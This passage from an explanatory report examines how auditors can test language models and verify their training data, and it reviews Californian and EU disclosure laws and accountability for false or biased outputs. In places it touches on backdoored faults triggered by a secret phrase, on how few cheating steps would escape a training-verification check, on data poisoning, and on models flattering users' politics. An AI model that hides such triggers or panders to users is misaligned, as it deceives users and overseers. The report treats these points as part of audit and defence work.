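The auditor needs about 300,000 prompts and should expect about three accusations in the answers. If a checking program wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, those three will be mixed with about 300 false alarms. At the same rate of accusations, a chatbot that answers 100 million prompts a day would make about 1,000 of them daily.

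Even this calculation holds only if the auditor's prompts resemble what users ask. If a planted fault appears only when the input contains a secret phrase, no realistic number of random prompts will find it. Casper and colleagues conclude that an auditor can show that a fault exists by questioning the model, but needs further assumptions to guarantee that one is absent.

The comparison with a driving test fails at this point because models are less predictable than people. An examiner can judge a driver in under an hour because people are broadly alike, and someone who parks well and checks the mirrors almost always knows what a red light means. All 19 models that Törnberg tested, however, favoured Arab names over white ones yet penalised African American English. Even with drivers, investigators of a fatal crash look beyond conduct and ask for phone records, medical history and the car's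 service log.

An auditor can still test for a rare harm once a complaint shows where to look. In the councillor's case, the auditor can ask the model about the councillor by name, in fifty wordings, and measure how often the accusation appears. Outputs are enough to establish both of the invented harms. They are much weaker evidence that a model has no others, and they don't show the cause.

### Auditing the company, the model and the product

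Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Large Language Models*, propose three kinds of audit, each with a different level of access:

- A governance audit examines the company that trains the model, including its procedures, incentives and division of responsibility. The auditor needs access to staff, premises, internal documents and information about the training data.
- A model audit examines the model before release. The auditor needs the model's parameters and its training data, but not the company's internal processes.
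- An application audit examines a product built on the model, both before launch and while people use it. Black-box access is usually enough.

Mökander and colleagues would assess discrimination mainly in application audits, because what counts as unjust depends on the use and the country. Scoring dialect lower might be defensible in a test of standard English for proofreaders, but not in screening people for a job stacking shelves. Model audits would cover more general qualities such as truthfulness, though with limited precision. Mökander and colleagues note that a model can do well on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA and still be unreliable in a specialised field.

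Each audit is supposed to inform the others. If a model audit found a dialect penalty, the auditor of the hiring product would check whether the shops had taken it into account. Applicants' complaints would go to the developer, and a governance audit would check whether it had acted on them.

Mökander and colleagues discuss five arrangements for who should do the auditing but don't pick one. A private firm that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, while a government agency might be slow. Mökander and colleagues also accept that no audit removes every risk.

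Governance audits need records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an invented bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to find out which version of the model was running, what instructions it had, and who had approved them. The answers may be scattered across configuration files and old emails.

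Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail, a dated log that combines technical events with human decisions. For pretraining, it would list each source of text, how the developer collected and filtered it, which version of the dataset went into training, and who approved any exceptions. They also provide free software that adds such a log to common development tools. An audit trail is much more useful to an investigator than a datasheet, which describes the data at one moment and need not name whoever made a decision.

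The log has to be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected. A common technique uses a hash, a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters even one letter. If every entry contains the hash of the entry before it, nobody can rewrite an old entry without breaking the chain. A company could still rebuild the whole chain undetected unless an outsider holds a copy of the latest hash. A hash also doesn't make an entry true. It can show that someone recorded "filtered for unreliable sites" in March, but not that the filter worked.

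### More access than a user has

When Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024, auditors of the leading commercial models had mostly received only black-box access. In 2021, while lobbying the EU over its AI law, Google had said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated and argue for two further kinds of access.

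White-box access lets the auditor examine and adjust the model's internal numbers. Software can then search for inputs that cause a failure, which is much more efficient than trial and error. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether a suppressed ability returns.

Internal access can provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect examples, but white-box access also allows them to train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model is less likely to be adapting its answers to the user's politics. The same method might work for dialect. However, a classifier could miss information that is present in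 the model in a different form.

"Outside-the-box" access covers everything around the model, including code, internal test results and training data. It helps auditors choose what to test. For example, an auditor who learned that a word list had removed many pages in a dialect would know to test that dialect. Auditors can also see whether a fault came from a deliberate choice, which is often disputed when people try to hold a developer to account.

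Auditors might leak trade secrets or the model itself, which is the usual objection to giving them access, but developers should take precautions rather than refuse all access. Casper and colleagues argue that other industries already handle this risk. Nuclear inspectors visit plants in person, and financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements. A developer could let auditors work in a secure room on its premises, or run their tests for them on its own servers. Employees may well be a greater risk than auditors, since rival companies regularly try to hire them.

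### What each level of data access can answer

Access to training data also comes in degrees. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptions of the data from access to the data itself. It divides access into membership queries, partial access and full access. In a membership query, someone submits a document and learns whether it is in the dataset. The table applies these levels to accuracy and bias.

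| Access | Question about accuracy | Question about bias | Still out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | Does the developer report filtering out unreliable sites? | Which languages and sources does it list? | Whether the description is true |
| Membership queries | Is this page about a false conviction in the data? | Is this community's website in the data? | Pages that nobody thinks to ask about |
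| Random sample | Roughly how many of the statements are false? | How much of the text is in a fairly common dialect? | Rare facts and small groups |
| Full dataset | What do all the pages naming the councillor say? | How do pages describe speakers of a rare dialect? | Pages that filters removed, and the effect on the model |

Descriptions of the data can show what steps a developer took to improve quality, but not whether the data represents a population. Shen and colleagues say an auditor needs the full dataset or a large enough random sample to determine that.

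A sample works well for common features but badly for rare ones. African American English made up 0.07% of the pages in C4 after filtering, so a sample of 10,000 pages would contain about seven. If five pages in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's mention the councillor, a sample of 10,000 pages has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of including any of them.

A sample would also give a misleading singleton rate, the measure that predicts how often a model invents arbitrary facts. Someone's birthday might appear ten times in the full corpus, but if it appears at all in a 1% sample, it will usually appear only once. The sample would make the data look much thinner than it is. (The auditor, not the developer, must also choose which documents go into the sample.)

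For the councillor, a membership query takes little effort and may be enough, provided it accepts a name as well as a whole document. But Shen and colleagues warn that it is not always clear what counts as membership. They mention a lawsuit against OpenAI in which an American court allowed copyright owners to inspect training data. An inspector who searched only for exact phrases could easily miss a reworded copy. They also cite an experiment in which a model completed a passage word for word even though none of the passage's word sequences were in its training text.

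An auditor cannot tell from the full dataset alone whether the model is fair, as Shen and colleagues also point out, and so still needs to run the paired tests.

### Testing whether a text was in the data

All of this assumes that the developer shows the auditor the data it actually used. The developer might include documents it never trained on, or leave out ones that would embarrass it. Omissions are harder to detect, because the auditor has to guess what is missing.

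Membership tests, which researchers usually call membership inference attacks, are used to infer from the model alone whether a document was in its training data. Training lowers a model's error on the text it sees, so an unusually low error on a document suggests that the model was trained on it. It is hard to decide what counts as unusual, because some text is easy to predict anyway. The minutes of a council meeting, for example, contain so many stock phrases that any model would predict them well, even one that wasn't trained on them.

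Tests for whether a single document was in a model's training data perform poorly. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried the available tests on models with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters, all trained on an open corpus called the Pile. In most settings the tests barely beat random guessing. A model retains little trace of a document it sees only a few times among a vast number of others. Documents outside the corpus also often share wording with documents inside it, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

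Stronger tests usually require training many comparison models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that the compute required makes these tests hard to apply to large models, while substitutes that need less compute are unreliable.

Membership tests work better when they combine many weak signals. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) adds up the evidence from separate paragraphs across whole documents and collections of documents, and reports the first successful tests on large language models. Suppose a test gives the right answer for 52% of paragraphs, which is useless for judging a single paragraph. Over 10,000 paragraphs, the expected number of right answers is 5,200, with a standard deviation of about 50, so a majority of wrong answers would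 be four standard deviations from the expected result. This assumes that the errors are independent. Errors on paragraphs by the same author probably aren't, so a real test would need more text.

A newspaper with a large archive might therefore get a usable answer, but the councillor, who has only one short page, would not. Publishers can also prepare by putting a unique invented sentence on their pages. If a model later gives that sentence an unusually high probability, it was almost certainly trained on it. Shen and colleagues list this technique among the more promising, though a developer might remove the sentence while cleaning the data.

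### Proving which data the developer used

A developer that cooperates can try to prove which data it trained on. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as any procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that certain data produced a certain model.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls it unworkable for an auditor to repeat the whole training and compare the results, partly because developers would not hand over their data and methods. The paper builds on an earlier method in which the developer saves snapshots of the model during training and the auditor repeats only the stretches between some of them. If a repeated stretch doesn't lead from one snapshot to the next, the developer's record is wrong.

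Choi and colleagues also use the fact that a model briefly does especially well on text it has just seen. A snapshot should therefore have a lower error on the text it was trained on most recently than later snapshots do. Checking for this can confirm that the developer used the text it declared, but Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that it does not reliably reveal text the developer secretly added.

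Their own system records a short fingerprint of the model and the data at every step of training, and links the records with hashes. It also repeats a random 1% of the steps to check them. A verifier with access to the model and its data can then check whether a given text was used. On models with up to two billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long with the system. Earlier methods based on cryptographic proofs took a little under a second per step for a model 200 times smaller.

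Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of undeclared text in the amounts that poisoning attacks require, but in their tests this text was spread evenly over the training. If the system reruns a random 1% of training steps, someone who cheats in k steps has a 0.99<sup>k</sup> chance of escaping detection, which is about 5% for 300 steps and 99% for a single step. A few hundred short documents could fit into one step, although their effect might fade during the rest of training.

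The practical version also assumes that a developer cannot tamper with a disguised program running on the developer's own computers. The team measured the slowdown over 100 million tokens, about 1/59,000 of Olmo 3's pretraining text. The result is encouraging, but nobody has yet used the system on a full-sized commercial run.

### Open models and OPEN-1B

Some developers avoid the problem of secret data by publishing everything, as with Olmo 3 and the Swiss model Apertus. Much of the best evidence on how data affects models comes from such projects, because researchers can search the text and repeat parts of the training.

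Publication still doesn't prove that the published data produced the published model. Someone who followed Olmo 3's recipe exactly would end up with slightly different parameters, because computers round numbers as they add them and different chips add in different orders. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each result is rounded back down, but adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. Such discrepancies start tiny and grow over thousands of training steps. An auditor who gets a different model therefore can't tell whether rounding or undeclared data caused the difference.

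In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed this uncertainty for one small model. Their company, Gensyn, wrote software that performs every calculation in a fixed order, so that different kinds of chips produce results identical to the last bit. They also fixed the order of the training text. Anyone can download the data and code, repeat a step on an ordinary computer, and check that the result matches the published hash. If even one undeclared document had affected that step, the hashes would differ.

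The training took 80,957 steps on 48 chips over about four weeks. Repeating them all on one such chip would take more than three and a half years, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps. The whole model can be audited, but the audit won't be complete until people have checked every step. Volunteers also depend on Gensyn's proprietary software until someone else writes a compatible version.

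The checks begin with the finished dataset. About 80% of OPEN-1B's data comes from two filtered web collections, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, and the team relied on the quality filters their creators had applied. Deas and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu had the smallest share of African American English of the corpora they examined. An auditor can prove that OPEN-1B was trained on the finished dataset and nothing else, but needs other sources to learn what the filters removed.

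Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that auditing does not eliminate bias, but their claim that it lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present is too strong. An auditor can be certain what is in the text, but the experiments on subliminal learning showed that reading it may not reveal what a model will learn from it.

### From a small model to a commercial one

OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 300 times as much computation, and leading commercial models probably took far more.

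Reproducible training is also slow. Gensyn's method took about five times as long as ordinary training on the same chips, or nearly seven times with hashing included, though Gensyn expects to make the hashing much faster. The larger Olmo 3 model trained for about 47 days before post-training, which would become almost eight months at a fifth of the speed. Few companies would accept that delay in a competitive market.

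The team used less precise numbers to save time, which also made the model worse. Its average error was about 0.2 higher than that of an ordinary version trained on the same text, meaning it gave the correct next token about 18% less probability on average. It scored 30.0 on a trivia test, compared with 50.1 for the similar-sized OLMo 2, though most of that gap probably reflects OLMo 2's ten times larger training set.

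Some obstacles would remain even with more computing power. OPEN-1B was only pretrained, while some of the gender bias shifts described earlier appeared in post-training. Reinforcement learning would be harder to replay because the model generates much of its own training text as it goes. A commercial developer would also have to let somebody see the data. It could give auditors access under confidentiality agreements, but then the public would have to trust the auditors instead of checking the steps itself.

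Finally, a proof about a model covers only that model. The rejected applicant dealt with a product that also had a system prompt, and perhaps filters and a search tool. An auditor would have to check the audit trail to confirm that the shops were using the version the proof covers.

Any developer can take a cheaper precaution now by calculating a hash of every file in the corpus before training starts and depositing the list with an independent body. If the councillor complained two years later and a court ordered a search, the company could not secretly delete the page with the accusation first, because the remaining files would no longer match the list. The list would not, however, prove that the model learned from those files alone.

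## What the law makes developers disclose about their data

California and the European Union both require developers to publish a description of their training data. Neither requires them to deposit hashes of the data with an independent body or let outsiders search it. Shen and colleagues note that no current law gives people a way to check whether a particular text was in a model's training data. A description may still be useful, depending on how much detail the law requires and what happens to developers that omit it.

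### California's "high-level summary"

California's AB 2013, also called the Training Data Transparency Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems to post "a high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. Orr counts twelve categories of required information, including the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned it, whether it includes copyrighted, personal or synthetic material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, also lists the owners of the datasets and the number of data points. The law does not define how general a "high-level summary" may be.

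Shen and colleagues traced the bill through the legislature and found that an earlier draft required more disclosure, calling for "a description" of the data. Opponents objected that the rules were vague, technically difficult and a threat to trade secrets. Legislators then changed the wording to "a high-level summary" and let developers give the number of data points as a general range. They also added exemptions, such as one for systems that operate aircraft.

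The California Labor Federation supported the bill because employers might use AI to hire and assess people, and it wanted workers like the rejected applicant to know about bias in the training data.

The law names no agency to enforce it and sets no standard format. Shen and colleagues expect enforcement to rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the state's Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private individuals can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but only if the missing disclosure caused them to lose money. They can win only a court order or the return of that money. The rejected applicant may have lost wages, but would struggle to show that a missing summary caused the loss.

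OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all published disclosures about their training data. OpenAI lists broad categories, such as public data, data from partners, and text from users and human trainers. Google posted one brief statement covering all its generative AI services, including Search, YouTube and Gemini, and acknowledged that its datasets "may include or reference" copyrighted material. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's document the most detailed of the three, but considered none specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

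Johnston noticed that Anthropic's document read like text written by its own chatbot, and concluded that the company and its peers do not take the law seriously. The style is weak evidence for that conclusion. A document drafted by a machine can be accurate if someone who knows the data has checked it, although readers can't tell whether anyone has.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued to block the law in 2025. It argued that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets, in breach of the Fifth Amendment, and compels it to speak, in breach of the First. It also argued that the law doesn't explain what consumers would do with the information, so the real beneficiaries would be competitors. A federal court in California denied the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing.

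Competitors and customers would learn very little from the summaries published so far, such as OpenAI's and Google's. That weakens xAI's argument that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, but strengthens its argument that disclosure does little for consumers.

### The EU template

The EU's AI Act goes further. Article 53(1)(d) requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the models' training content. This includes developers of free and open-source models. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The template appears in the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

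| Part of the template | What the developer must give | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and model | Contact details, model versions, date of release in the EU, any model it modified | Data behind the model it modified |
| Size and type of data | One of three size bands for each medium, latest collection date, languages | Exact size and the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | Names and links for "large" datasets | Names of smaller datasets |
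| Private datasets | Whether it licensed data, and the names of other private datasets if publicly known | Names of licensing partners |
| Crawled data | Names and behaviour of crawlers, dates, kinds of site, the top 10% of domain names | Other domain names and individual pages |
| User data | Whether it used data from the model's users or from its other services | Amounts |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market | Use of models to clean or label data |
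| Other sources | A general description, for example of text that people wrote or labelled for the developer | Details of individual datasets |
| Processing | How it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content | How it selected data for quality |

The size bands are very wide. For text, the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens would fall in the same band as a corpus several thousand times smaller. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* welcomes the template's structure, which resembles the group's own proposal, but criticizes the Commission for replacing precise figures for size and composition with approximate ranges.

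A public dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of the same kind that the developer used, so no developer has to name more than 33 text datasets. A developer with Olmo 3's mix of data could leave out Wikipedia, because it makes up so little of the text.

The list of domain names ranks sites by how much content the developer took from them. Small companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. A small-town news site that accused the councillor would probably not appear on the list. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer questions about unlisted sites from copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest. The list covers only sites that the developer crawled or paid someone to crawl. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer that used it has to name Common Crawl but none of the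 sites in it.

The last row of the table matters most for bias. The template covers how developers removed illegal content but expressly excludes choices made to improve the model's capability. A developer could therefore run a quality filter that discards most of the text in a minority dialect without disclosing it. Unlike the datasheet that Gebru and colleagues proposed, the template has no questions about errors in the data or how representative it is, apart from a field for regional or demographic characteristics. Developers need to fill in that field only if the information is readily available and "relevant and practicable".

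The Commission's notice presents these limits as a balance between protecting trade secrets and informing the people the summary should help. The groups it names include copyright holders, researchers, and companies that build products on a model and want to assess how diverse its data is to prevent discrimination. The template is much more useful to copyright holders than to those companies.

The duty to publish has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. Developers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission allows them to leave gaps if the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to find, as long as they explain why.

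A developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the data.

### How developers have filled it in

Before enforcement began, developers published little about their data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies on how much they disclose. In its December 2025 edition, companies tended to score poorly on disclosing how they acquired their data and what it contained, as they had in 2023 and 2024. Among the six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place to fifth and sixth, while AI21 and Anthropic rose from fourth and fifth to first and second. These ranks are only relative, since the data remained opaque across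 the industry.

That same month, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released major models in the EU since August without a meaningful summary. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched again in January 2026 and found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller organisations, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that Microsoft had not labelled as a summary.

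They assessed the five documents on 242 measures. Each measure earned 1 point if the information was sufficient, 0.5 if it was partly sufficient and 0 if it was missing or useless, and important measures counted for more. They combined the results into a transparency score, which covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness score, which covers whether people can find and understand it.

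Apertus, the open Swiss model, scored highest, with 92.90% for transparency and 97.14% for usefulness. Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33.30% and 24.54%. When asked whether it had trained Phi-4 on public data, Microsoft replied that it follows the laws on personal information.

These scores measure how well a developer filled in the form, not how much it revealed. Bria, which reported using only licensed data, had little to disclose under the template and still scored 94.74% for usefulness. The assessors also could not compare the documents with the training data. One of them scored each document and the other checked the result, and they recorded no disagreements. They did not test the scheme with the summaries' intended users. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a March 2026 article for Tech Policy Press, the team accepts that the template has significant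 shortcomings but calls the mandate "our best chance" for now of seeing what leading models learn from.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before the enforcement deadline. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) covers the 39 summaries found by 7 August. Most earned about a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No developer had listed the websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl without specifying which of its crawls they used, so nobody could look up the pages. Some wording was too vague to commit the developer to anything, such as a statement that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content.

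The team's running tally, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, and another 46 models appear to need one. All six leading developers have now published at least one summary. The table gives some of the grades.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
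| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

None of the graded summaries from the six leading developers scored above C+ on either measure. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is typical. It names only one dataset, Common Crawl. Where the template calls for domain names, OpenAI gives types of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". OpenAI says its crawling began in about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, so the date can't be when its crawler first visited a page. It also answers "no" when asked whether it trained on users' interactions with the model, but "yes" for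 its other products, including ChatGPT. Both answers may be true if nobody had used the new model yet, but a ChatGPT user who read only the first would be misled.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office can ask developers for information beyond what they choose to publish. It sent its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, received additional questions.

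Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It targeted those that had not published the training-data form or had not replied to informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The first requests followed a series of security incidents at AI companies. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, as saying she is ready to take every step needed to make companies meet their obligations.

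Companies must answer the Commission's requests. If one doesn't, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to respond. It can also evaluate models itself and order a company to take specific measures. This is much closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than a published form is, because a forum, here the Commission, can now question a developer and impose consequences. But none of the questions Euractiv reported concerned errors or social bias in the data. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also treated the security incidents as the first test of the rules.

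### Data quality in high-risk systems

Article 10(3) of the AI Act deals with errors and skews in the data behind high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants. It requires training and test data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Shen and colleagues consider this difficult but not impossible to meet, because the qualifications leave room for judgement. The Act also requires developers of these systems to document how they collected and processed the data, and to tell deployers about the datasets.

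These duties do not apply yet. Those for hiring software were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk systems built into products such as machinery start on 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Even then, it may be hard to decide whose data must be representative. A firm might build the shops' scoring tool from a general-purpose model and a page of instructions, without training anything. That firm would be responsible for the tool, but the dialect penalty could come from a corpus it has never seen. A public summary would not be enough for the firm to check whether that corpus was representative.

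### Why developers keep their data secret

A carefully chosen mix of training data is expensive to develop, and competitors could copy it if they knew what it was. Shen and colleagues note, for example, that outsiders know little about which data gave DeepSeek's R1 model its skill in mathematics and coding. The risk of copying is a strong reason for developers not to publish exact proportions or their rules for choosing text. It is a weaker reason to withhold a list of websites, since site owners can often see from their own records which crawlers have visited. It is weaker still as a reason not to disclose these details confidentially to a regulator, which is how developers meet most of their other duties under the AI Act.

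Another reason for the secrecy is copyright litigation, which Orr argues has encouraged developers to hide how they build their datasets. A developer that lists a collection of pirated books in its training data gives the books' authors evidence against it, so it may prefer a small penalty for poor disclosure to a large infringement claim. In California, where the penalty is $2,500 per violation, that could be a rational choice. But avoiding such claims is a weak justification for secrecy, because one purpose of the EU summary is to help copyright holders enforce their rights. The developers' best reply is that courts haven't settled when training on copyrighted work is lawful, so a company can face years of litigation over something that turns out to be legal.

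Security and privacy also give developers reasons to withhold some details. A list of the sites a developer crawls most heavily would help someone plant documents in the training data. Releasing the text itself could expose personal information, since Elazar and colleagues found many email addresses and phone numbers in open corpora. Neither concern applies to a general account of which filters the developer used and what they removed.

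Apertus and Pleias earned top grades, so a thorough summary of training data is possible. But developers that build on open data have less to lose by describing it, and OpenAI or Google might lose something by doing the same.

### Three gaps in disclosure policy

Shen and colleagues argue that transparency laws can fail even if developers obey them. They identify a specification gap, an enforcement gap and an impact gap.

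A specification gap arises when a law doesn't require the information needed to achieve its purpose. California legislators hoped that AB 2013 would help reduce bias, but readers can't tell from the high-level summary it requires whether the data represents a population. The EU template has the same weakness.

The enforcement gap is the difference between what the law requires developers to disclose and what they publish, including whether it is true. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosure with American food labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet the agencies responsible for labels later stopped checking random samples. Between 1998 and 2008, the administration won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Food labels are also much easier to check than training-data summaries,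 because a laboratory can measure the vitamins in a carton of juice, but nobody can confirm a summary by testing the model alone.

Europe's record suggests that the threat of fines narrows part of this gap. In January, Blankvoort and colleagues could find no summaries from the six leading developers, but all six had published some within months of the enforcement date. The quality of those summaries suggests that a deadline more easily gets developers to publish a summary than to put useful information in it.

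The impact gap concerns what happens after disclosure. Customers can't reward careful developers if every capable model was trained on much the same web pages. Developers may also adapt to the rule without changing their conduct. When American law required food companies to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because a company was less likely to be punished for reporting too much than too little. Google's statement that its data "may include" copyrighted material could work the same way. It protects Google from the charge of hiding something without identifying the material Google used. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosure rules for journalists, researchers and campaign groups who can interpret the details, since most consumers will never read the disclosures.

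Orr's criticism would apply even to a complete and accurate list of contents. People need to know why a developer included or removed something before they can contest the decision, and a list does not give the reasons. Developers build datasets through many improvised choices, but the documentation later presents these as an orderly process, so readers cannot tell that the developer could have chosen differently.

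The word list used to filter C4 illustrates Orr's argument. People who know that the list came from a search-engine project have a good reason to question its use on medical and legal pages, and a list of the corpus's contents would not have told them where it came from. The argument is less convincing for copyright, because a publisher that finds its site on a list of crawled domains can object straight away, whatever the developer's reasons were. Published reasons can also be excuses thought up afterwards, unless the developer recorded them when it made the decision.

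### What the rejected applicant would learn

Suppose that the shops in the invented case had used GPT-6 Astra and that the rejected applicant found OpenAI's summary. (There is no evidence that this model penalises the applicant's dialect. Its summary is simply a real one to test.)

The applicant would learn that the model's training data contains more than 10 trillion tokens of text and is "Multilingual, with strong English coverage". The summary names no dialect of English. In the field for demographic and other characteristics, OpenAI writes that the corpus "aims to provide broad topical, geographic, linguistic, and format coverage", but does not report whether it achieved this. The summary mentions filtering for quality several times without explaining how the filters define quality or what they removed. The summary also states that OpenAI and its vendors created some of the training data,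 in part with "experienced professionals", but not whether anyone checked how those people judged writing in different dialects.

A better summary might not help the applicant much. A developer could earn full marks by answering every question in the template, none of which is about dialects or quality filters. This specification gap matters more to the applicant than poor enforcement. The applicant would also have to find out which model the shops used before looking for its summary.

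Orr's test would be more useful, because the developer would have to explain which filters it used, how much text in the dialect each one removed, and why it kept a filter after seeing the result. If the developer had never measured how much text each filter removed, the applicant could fairly object to that too. These answers still wouldn't prove that the model lowers scores for the dialect, because a skewed corpus does not always produce a biased model. To prove that, the applicant would need a paired test of the scoring tool, which neither AB 2013 nor the EU's training-data summary requires anyone to run.

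## Who answers for a false or discriminatory output

Even if a paired test proved that the shops' scoring tool marks down a minority dialect, it would not settle who is accountable to the rejected applicant. People wrote the text on websites, a crawler operator copied it, a developer selected it and trained the model, and the shops used the model on applicants, so each can blame another.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing: many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, apply them to machine learning. (Nissenbaum is one of the co-authors.)

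### Four barriers to accountability

Nissenbaum adopted the view that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault. When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to tell who caused it. In the hiring case, the people who wrote the web pages may have done nothing wrong, and Common Crawl copies pages without checking their accuracy. The developer had no part in choosing the shops' staff, and the shops never saw the training data.

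In 2022, Cooper and colleagues called tracing such harms "an addressable technical challenge" for engineers. Later experiments with influence functions suggest this was too optimistic for a single answer from a large model, though engineers can still use good logs to identify which model, instructions and filters were in use.

Bugs make it hard to tell whether anyone was at fault. Programmers have long treated some errors as unavoidable, and this excuse is more plausible for statistical models. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94%. If it misses a tumour, its makers can say that this was among the 6% of cases they expected it to get wrong. A chatbot's developer could cite the theorem on hallucination in the same way. But developers influence how readily a model answers when it is unsure, so its error rate can partly reflect their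 decisions, even if nobody intended the particular error.

Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Air Canada came close to blaming the computer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, when it argued, in effect, that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages, without finding out why the chatbot had given that answer.

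Ownership without liability means companies claim the rewards of owning a system without answering for the harm it does. They may cite trade secrets to refuse audits, and disclaim responsibility in their terms of service. In 2023 Jeffery Battle, an American aerospace educator, sued Microsoft because its search engine, Bing, had mixed up his biography with that of a convicted criminal with a very similar name. A federal court sent the dispute to private arbitration under Microsoft's terms of use. An arbitrator can award money, but the public usually learns nothing about what went wrong. The councillor might avoid arbitration, since terms of use don't normally bind someone who never accepted them.

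### The right to accurate data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) seems to offer the councillor the simplest route. It requires companies that process information about identifiable people to keep it accurate. People can ask a company to correct or erase errors about them, and to disclose what data it holds on them and where the data came from. The councillor would have to show that the accusation was false, but not how the model produced it.

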